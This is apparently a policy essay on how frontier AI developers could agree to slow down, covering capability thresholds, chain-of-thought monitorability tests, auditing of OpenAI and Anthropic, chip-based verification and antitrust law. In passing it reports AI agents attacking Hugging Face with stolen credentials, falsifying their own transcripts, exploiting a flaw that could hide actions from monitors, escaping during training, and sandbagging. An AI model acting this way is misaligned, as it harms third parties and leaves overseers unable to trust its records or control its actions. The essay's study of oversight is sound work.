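AI systems that help with research may speed this up. METR estimated that the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, mainly because of automation, with a plausible range from 30% faster to three times as fast. But *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. That assessment would have helped anyone trying to set a compute threshold.

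Perplexity is a better measure of capability than compute, because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity much better than compute alone for pacing, but was unsure it was exactly the right measure. Compute is still useful for deciding which training runs to examine more closely.

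### Dangerous capabilities and combined indices

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure more directly what people are worried about. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones.

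These definitions make sense, but they do not produce a score. Somebody has to judge whether success at a set of exercises amounts to a new way of causing severe harm, so two companies could run the same tests and decide differently. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and decided on 1 September that it had. A poor result can also mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full capability. In April 2025 OpenAI still listed sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, among the areas for which it was developing evaluations.

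Combined indices average the results of many benchmarks, so no single weak test decides the score, but the benchmarks keep changing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current index and 14 legacy ones. One of the legacy tests is MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional knowledge. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) chose it in March 2025 as one of the five tests in *HELM Capabilities*, based partly on whether the best models were already close to the maximum score.

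Retiring tests that have become too easy makes sense for ranking new models, but it would change what a limit of 60 on such an index meant. Developers would have to renegotiate the limit after every revision or keep using an old version that no longer distinguished between the best models. An average can also hide a dangerous jump in one capability. If a model gains 45 points on a cybersecurity test and nothing elsewhere, an equally weighted index of nine tests rises by only five points.

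### One model, several scores

Testers can get very different results from the same model even when they use the same benchmark. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains that a score depends on the model, its settings, the software around it (the harness) and the scoring method. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi noted that in November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting but was tied with its rivals at 62 at the next setting down.

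GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more extreme case. This benchmark consists of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models, because the standard harness is the same for everyone. The 99.9% score seems more relevant to a safety limit, since anyone attempting something ambitious with a model will use the best software available. A common threshold needs to be both fair to competitors and realistic about danger, which in this case requires different scores.

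METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. In June it published three time horizons for the model and said the figures were not robust. If a shared limit had fallen between the highest and lowest figures, the developer could have cited METR to argue that the model was allowed, and a critic could have cited it to argue that the model was forbidden.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate at each length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks long enough for the model to fail often. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models.

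The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March METR corrected an assumption in its analysis, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If developers had agreed to stop at 12 hours, a correction of that size could have moved an unchanged model from 13 hours to 10.4, below the limit.

METR published its uncertainty and corrected its work openly. Developers could agree in advance on the harness, the effort setting and how to handle disputed runs. The UK's AI Security Institute and a group called EvalEval are already working to make benchmark results reproducible (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*). But an agreement would still need a safety margin. If a test can be wrong by 20%, developers who want to stay below 12 hours should stop at a measured 10 hours.

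### Monitorability as the condition for continuing

OpenAI proposes monitorability as the condition for passing the first threshold. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes three kinds of evaluation. Each compares what a monitor (usually another AI model) concludes with something the testers already know.

- *Intervention.* The testers change something about a task, such as adding a hint, and see that the model's answer changes. The monitor has to recognise from the written reasoning that the hint made a difference.
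- *Process.* A problem has more than one possible method of solution, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- *Outcome-property.* The model's work may have a certain property, such as containing a shortcut that the user would not want. The monitor has to say whether it does.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that most of the leading reasoning models it studied were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and OpenAI found no meaningful harm to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use.

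It also found that a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, which made it easier to monitor but took more computing power to run. This makes one weakness of perplexity seem less serious, because a perplexity limit would hold back the base model and encourage developers to seek gains from written reasoning, which people can read. But the limit would improve safety in this way only if the written reasoning still accurately reflected what the model was doing.

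The later results for Astra are less reassuring. OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined since the previous model but had not disappeared. These results don't establish whether Astra should have passed, because there was no agreed pass mark.

To set a common capability threshold, developers would have to agree on how to measure models against it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that it is unclear how to quantify monitorability, or even which tasks to measure it on. Developers would also have to use the same monitor, because a model that fails with one monitor could pass with a better one.

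The pass mark has to count false alarms as well as missed problems, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every problem but be useless. One simple score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, while one that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones scores about 0.86. But the two errors don't matter equally in practice. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the Hugging Face attack, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of that many harmless items would have given staff about 700 false alarms.

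Measuring rare failures requires large tests. If a monitor catches every problem in 300 test cases, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 problems of that kind. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. Even then, the result applies only if the model behaves in the test as it does in real work. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, according to Free Press Journal.

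Redwood proposes a complementary measure, opaque serial depth, which testers can work out from a model's design rather than its behaviour. It is roughly the longest chain of computation the model can perform without passing through readable text. A model with greater depth could do more reasoning that nobody can read, but it does not necessarily do so, which is why Redwood does not regard the measure as a replacement for monitorability tests.

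Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* also suggests testing what models can do without written reasoning. The tests would include near-frontier prototypes that companies use only internally. Including them matters because an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

Pachocki's suggested milestone is a successor to today's monitors, so developers would be agreeing now to pass a test of a tool that nobody has built. They could still set the required results in advance, because the outcome-property tests compare a monitor's verdict with the truth and do not depend on how the monitor reaches it. Setting those results would be a much clearer commitment than promising to wait for better monitoring.

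### What developers do once a measure binds

Developers currently publish benchmark scores to impress customers, so they want high scores. A capability limit would give a company near the threshold a reason to want a lower score on the test used to measure it. The company could lower its score honestly by keeping the model weaker, or it could seek capabilities that the test doesn't measure.

A company can comply with a technical threshold without the rule achieving its purpose, as happened with US export controls on computer chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with the ability to exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing speed but a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similar version of a newer chip,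 and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

Under a perplexity limit, a developer could stop the first stage of training just before the threshold and use the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning. It could also leave out training data that resembles the test text and teach the model those subjects later. Under a compute limit, it could concentrate on more efficient methods. Most of these are ordinary engineering choices, so an overseer would struggle to show that a developer had made them to avoid the limit.

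A developer could also make a model appear to fall below a capability limit by testing it repeatedly and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose the limit forbids models that can solve at least half of a certain kind of problem, and each test consists of 50 such problems. A model that can solve 55% of them has about a one in five chance of scoring below half on a single test. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to about two in three. The agreement should therefore fix the number of tests beforehand and require developers to report every result.

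Using several measures would make the limit harder to avoid. Developers could agree to stop when a model crosses either a perplexity limit or a limit on dangerous capabilities, and test it again after reinforcement learning. The second measure would catch some of what the first misses, but would also stop some harmless models. Developers would also need to revise the limits quickly. The United States took a year to remove the data-rate condition from its chip rule. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, a company could now do about two years of research at the old pace during a delay that long.

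## Whether outsiders can check what a developer does

Most ways of getting around a capability limit work only if nobody outside the company can see them. Checking on a developer can mean testing a finished model, auditing how the company behaves, or confirming that it has not begun a training run, and each of these needs a different kind of access.

| Task | Access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
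| Testing a finished model | Use of the model, preferably with its safeguards off and its written reasoning visible | Models the developer keeps to itself, events during training, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test |
| Auditing a company's conduct | Internal documents and messages, records of what models did, and private conversations with staff | Anything nobody recorded, and records the company does not hand over |
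| Confirming that a training run has not begun | A count of the company's chips, records of what they are doing, and visits to data centres | Undeclared chips, and research small enough to need only a few |

In the Hugging Face case, tests of OpenAI's released models would have missed the internal research model that drove most of the attack. An auditor who read internal messages in June might have learned that agents had been communicating. A chip inspector would probably have noticed nothing, because running tests is an ordinary use of chips.

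### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each published its results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The companies tested the models through the kind of API access that paying software developers use, with some safeguards relaxed.

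Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes.

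A competitor has more reason to look for faults than an assessor who hopes to be hired again. But two companies that test each other also have a reason to be polite, since each will publish results about the other. In this exercise neither company saw how the other trained its models, what it was using internally or whether it followed its own rules.

The exchange also depended on goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Musk's proposal that developers test one another's models would need firmer terms.

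### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is one of the most detailed public examples of outsiders examining a frontier developer's records. OpenAI invited the three researchers for two days at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, after they questioned how it had assembled the data and whether the data were complete.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample could easily have left out agents that used the message board but declined to attack anyone. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

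The researchers then tested the new set for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method, because a company hiding something would have to remove it consistently from two sets of records.

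OpenAI let the team question nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The team could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. It also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

Anyone who plans to audit an AI company from its records should consider whether the company's AI agents have altered them. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that some had made the record show a different command from the one they had run. It estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. The ones it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden changes.

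The team analysed the transcripts with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. One AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive, and another suggested that the behaviour was less worrying than it seemed because other agents on the message board had approved it.

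METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's model would reduce the risk of lies going unnoticed, but the company under investigation would have to let a competitor's model read its records.

The agreed questions did not include how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would cover that and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

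METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a summary, and the researchers could not disclose in it what OpenAI had removed.

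In three weeks, two people with access to the code found faults that OpenAI had missed. This is good evidence that outsiders can help a company that wants to find its mistakes, but weaker evidence that they could catch a company trying to hide them, because OpenAI decided what the two could see.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who are meant to stay longer and have more access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

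Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for a first phase. The table shows the terms of five of the arrangements at the two companies, as described by Reuters, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

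| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI for four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
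| Transluce, at OpenAI for six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Results for released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

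OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the one Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not pre-approved.

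Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it hard for an employee to report a problem the company would rather not confirm. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. All three consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

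thezvi also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious gap. If Transluce discovered that a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack was dangerous, it could tell OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not Hugging Face.

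OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The pilots are still useful, and OpenAI offered them voluntarily. Amodei expects competitors to copy each other's good practices, but OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise the same day and then offered weaker terms two months later. A shared standard for access would have made it harder to weaken the terms.

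### What outsiders learned at Anthropic

METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic shows what outsiders can do with better access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR interviewed employees and used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic keeps this assessment separate from the work of the embedded evaluators.

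In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of its report. The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

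The public statement was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the speedup was well below two. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference.

The public still has to trust METR about most of the rest. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster.

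McCandlish's argument is reasonable, because facts that show how dangerous a research method is may also show others how to use it. The argument is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares. Readers cannot tell whether safety or the company's commercial interest mattered more in any given redaction, and METR can say that it objects to a redaction but cannot reveal what was removed.

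A government can demand records that a company would rather keep private. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Disputes over evidence in that case would go to a judge, while disagreements between OpenAI and Transluce go to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's committee.

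### Why a company's own auditor tends to be lenient

An auditor that depends on the company it audits for income can lose money by being honest. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, the report costs the auditor $10 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being found out, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million for honesty to be more profitable.

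Even an honest auditor can choose a slightly easier test or give the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear. Companies can also pick auditors that are already lenient.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For two years, the researchers left about half of 473 factories under the existing system and changed the rules for the others:

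- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but according to the technicians' measurements, 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors.

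The factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the factories' readings typically varied). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

In the example with the $2 million client, random assignment and central payment remove most of the cost of a harsh report, because the factory can no longer dismiss the auditor. Repeating the measurements increases the chance of catching a lenient report. The experiment is strong evidence that these incentives matter, but auditing factories in Gujarat differs from auditing frontier AI developers in several ways.

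Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, so central payment would not change its incentives much. But it could lose access, since a developer that disliked its findings could invite someone else next time. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that it had tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The most important part of the Gujarat reform for an unpaid evaluator would be that companies could not choose or remove their auditors.

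Central payment would matter more for Accenture, which is due to receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years. The contract is worth only about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of about $70 billion, but it probably matters far more to the managers of the unit that does the work.

The market for AI audits is also smaller. With hundreds of factories, an auditor that loses one client can find another, and a regulator can easily assign auditors at random. There are perhaps half a dozen American frontier developers and only a few groups able to assess them. An overseer could still assign those groups to companies for fixed terms, pay them from a common fund and forbid the companies from dismissing them. Random assignment would add less, because METR would end up assessing one of the largest developers fairly often anyway.

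Gujarat's technicians could also repeat a measurement that had a clear legal limit. There is no agreed standard for what makes an AI company safe, but a second group could re-read a random sample of the transcripts the first group examined, or rerun some of its tests. This might be easier than measuring smoke again, because a transcript that the company has to preserve does not change.

The last difference is that Gujarat's regulator could act on an honest report by closing a factory, so accurate figures gave factories a reason to clean up. An evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic has no such power, and the auditor that each signatory of the White House Accord must hire by the end of December reports to the company's board. Better incentives should make these reports more accurate, but the Gujarat experiment gives little reason to expect accurate reports to change what companies do unless somebody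 can act on them.

### Confirming that a training run has not begun

A pause is harder to check than a model because there is nothing to test. Inspectors have to show that a company is not using its chips for something forbidden. The same chips are probably serving customers or running permitted research, so high electricity use at a data centre is weak evidence of a violation.

A very large training run needs many chips for a long time, which helps inspectors. The table gives rough figures for a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which California's law begins to apply. The figures are for Nvidia H100 chips, each assumed to do 400 trillion useful calculations a second and use about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

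| Number of chips | Time needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9 to 10 months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

Newer chips would shorten these times. But a developer that tries to stay inconspicuous by using fewer chips still has to train for longer, which gives inspectors more chances to find the run. A check could work like this:

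1. *Count the chips.* The company declares where its chips are. Inspectors compare the list with the manufacturer's delivery records and visit data centres to confirm that the chips are there.
2. *Record the work.* The company logs what its chips do. During training, it regularly makes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It gives the fingerprints to the inspectors, who cannot reconstruct the model from them.
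3. *Check a sample.* Inspectors choose some chips or some periods at random. The company has to show what was running, and they repeat a small part of it to see whether they get the same result.
4. *Ask people.* Inspectors interview staff privately, and employees can report violations without losing their jobs.

Yonadav Shavit worked out the method of fingerprints and repeated calculations in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Inspectors can rely on a small random sample of chips. If a company used 10,000 of its million chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. According to the table, the run would last through about nine monthly inspections, so they would almost certainly come across it.

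Outsiders would still have to tell training apart from other uses of the chips. In the first stage of training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data with each other, which looks quite different from answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because much of it consists of the model producing text, as it does for customers. A pause that covered only the first stage would therefore be easier to verify, but it would leave out reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's agent escaped in September.

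Sampling also cannot find chips that the company never declared. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Delivery records can therefore be badly wrong, although a large American company with auditors and shareholders would find it much harder than a smuggler to hide a data centre.

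*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for governments to check one another's large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think the six together could eventually give governments confidence in these checks, even if one method failed. But many of the devices do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

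Companies in one country could start with simpler methods. Anthropic's current delay would be a good trial. METR's embedded team could compare the old and new training schedules and check the records of which jobs are running on which chips. The team might still struggle to tell a small experiment from the start of the next model, because it cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic could solve this by showing the team only the delayed model's architecture. Clubic reports that the company is generally willing to share such details for a strong enough reason, after internal approval.

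Outsiders would still miss most small-scale research. Baker and colleagues considered only work that uses thousands of advanced chips. MIRI proposes a much lower monitoring limit of 16 H100s, and that many chips would take about five years to reach the size of training run it wants to ban. But researchers can test a new training method on 16 chips, or work it out on paper.

Developers can improve their training methods during a pause on large runs, which makes later runs more productive. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same chips would achieve about 2.8 times as much after a one-year pause. A developer could therefore obey the pause and follow it with an unusually large jump in capability, and inspectors would have no violation to report. The agreement could reduce this danger by requiring developers to resume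 with smaller runs and test each model before training the next.

### Trade secrets, stolen models and too few experts

Developers worry that an evaluator will take what it learns to a competitor. This objection is stronger when the same evaluator works at several companies, as METR already does at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic addresses it by isolating METR's embedded team, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what that team sees.

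Keeping a separate evaluation team at each company protects secrets but loses some of the benefit of sharing an evaluator, because nobody can notice when two developers have the same fault. To recover some of that benefit, the overseer could have every team fill in the same short report on incidents and failed safeguards. A small central group would read the reports without seeing how anyone trains a model.

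Developers also want time to repair a fault before an evaluator publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI included this among seven principles for assessors. Software companies commonly ask for the same when researchers find security holes. The request is sensible as long as there is a deadline, because without one a company could delay publication by never finishing the repair.

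Redactions need a similar limit. METR discloses whether its conclusions depended on evidence that a company removed, which is a good start, but the company still decides what to remove. A government agency or a common overseer could read the full report and settle disputes. It could also set a date for publishing the redacted passages, since most commercial secrets in AI are worth much less after a year or two.

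Model theft is easier to guard against because evaluators can usually run the model on the company's own computers, without a copy of the weights. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. Some caution about evaluators is still justified, because METR disclosed two security incidents this year, one involving the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

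The shortage of experts will take longer to fix. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that anything they don't have time to read will go unreviewed. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports his view, because three people could only get through the transcripts by delegating to AI agents that made mistakes.

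Finding qualified, independent reviewers is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Reviewers must understand frontier models well enough to notice when a test has gone wrong, and must neither own shares in a developer nor hope to work for one, so finding them takes time. Narrow assignments help, because SecureBio can review a chapter on biological weapons without knowing how to audit a training run. For some time, though, the same few organisations would have to do the broader work for every developer, so a problem that METR overlooks could go unnoticed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An overseer with a limited budget could pay a second group to repeat a sample of METR's work.

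## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Developers can probably exchange warnings about dangerous models without much legal risk, but an agreement to slow down is far riskier, and a court might refuse to consider the reasons for it. If outside inspectors confirmed that every frontier developer had stopped training on the same day, their reports would reassure the developers but could also help someone sue them.

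### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that slows down on its own cannot violate it.

Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

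1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made such an agreement, and the court does not consider whether they had a good reason. Holland & Knight expects the outcome for any pacing agreement to depend on which of the two methods the court uses.

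Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a pause could fall into the second group because developers that pause together promise one another to hold back new products. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Developers could keep selling their existing models during a pause, but they compete largely by releasing better ones.

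The *NCAA* case allows a narrow exception. American colleges had agreed to limit how many football games appeared on television, plainly a limit on output. The Court still used the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its competing teams agree on some things. It then struck the limit down anyway. AI developers would find it hard to use this exception, since OpenAI can sell ChatGPT without agreeing on anything with Google.

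Competitors would have a better chance of defending an agreement to slow down if it were a minor part of useful joint work. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it does not guarantee that any company slows down.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

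In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

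The Court held that companies could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already chosen competition. It did not decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. The defense it rejected is close to the central argument for pacing, that competition makes developers move faster than is safe.

A developer could argue instead that a safety agreement gives customers a product they value more, which is a benefit to competition that a court can weigh. But this argument works best when the danger is to customers. If a pause is meant to protect bystanders such as Hugging Face, much of its benefit falls outside the market the court is examining.

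A good cause has not helped defendants much in other cases. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might well have improved their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

The most useful precedent for developers is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago let doctors defend a boycott of chiropractors by showing a genuine and reasonable concern for patients that no less restrictive measure could have met. The association later lost, partly because it could have tried to educate the public instead. Developers using this defense would likewise have to show that they could not have reduced the danger without agreeing to slow down. The decision does not bind courts in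 California, where most developers are based.

Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not customers. That seems possible for a monitored pause triggered by a dangerous test result. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled that way.

### The four versions of a pause

Felstead applies this law to Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, in which several developers stop related work after a failed evaluation. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to pausing.

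If each developer decides alone to slow down, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and therefore little legal risk. Felstead agrees with Anthropic that a pause by one company would achieve little. He also recalls the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

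A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Because the developers promise each other to supply less, a court could treat the agreement as a "naked" limit on output, meaning one that isn't part of a useful joint project, and rule it illegal without considering the safety justification.

In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the evaluations and tells them when to pause. Felstead finds this more defensible, but not legally safe. One company's failed evaluation would still stop another company's work, and each would presumably sign only because it expected the others to. Courts have long treated separate contracts as one conspiracy when every party knew the plan depended on the others joining.

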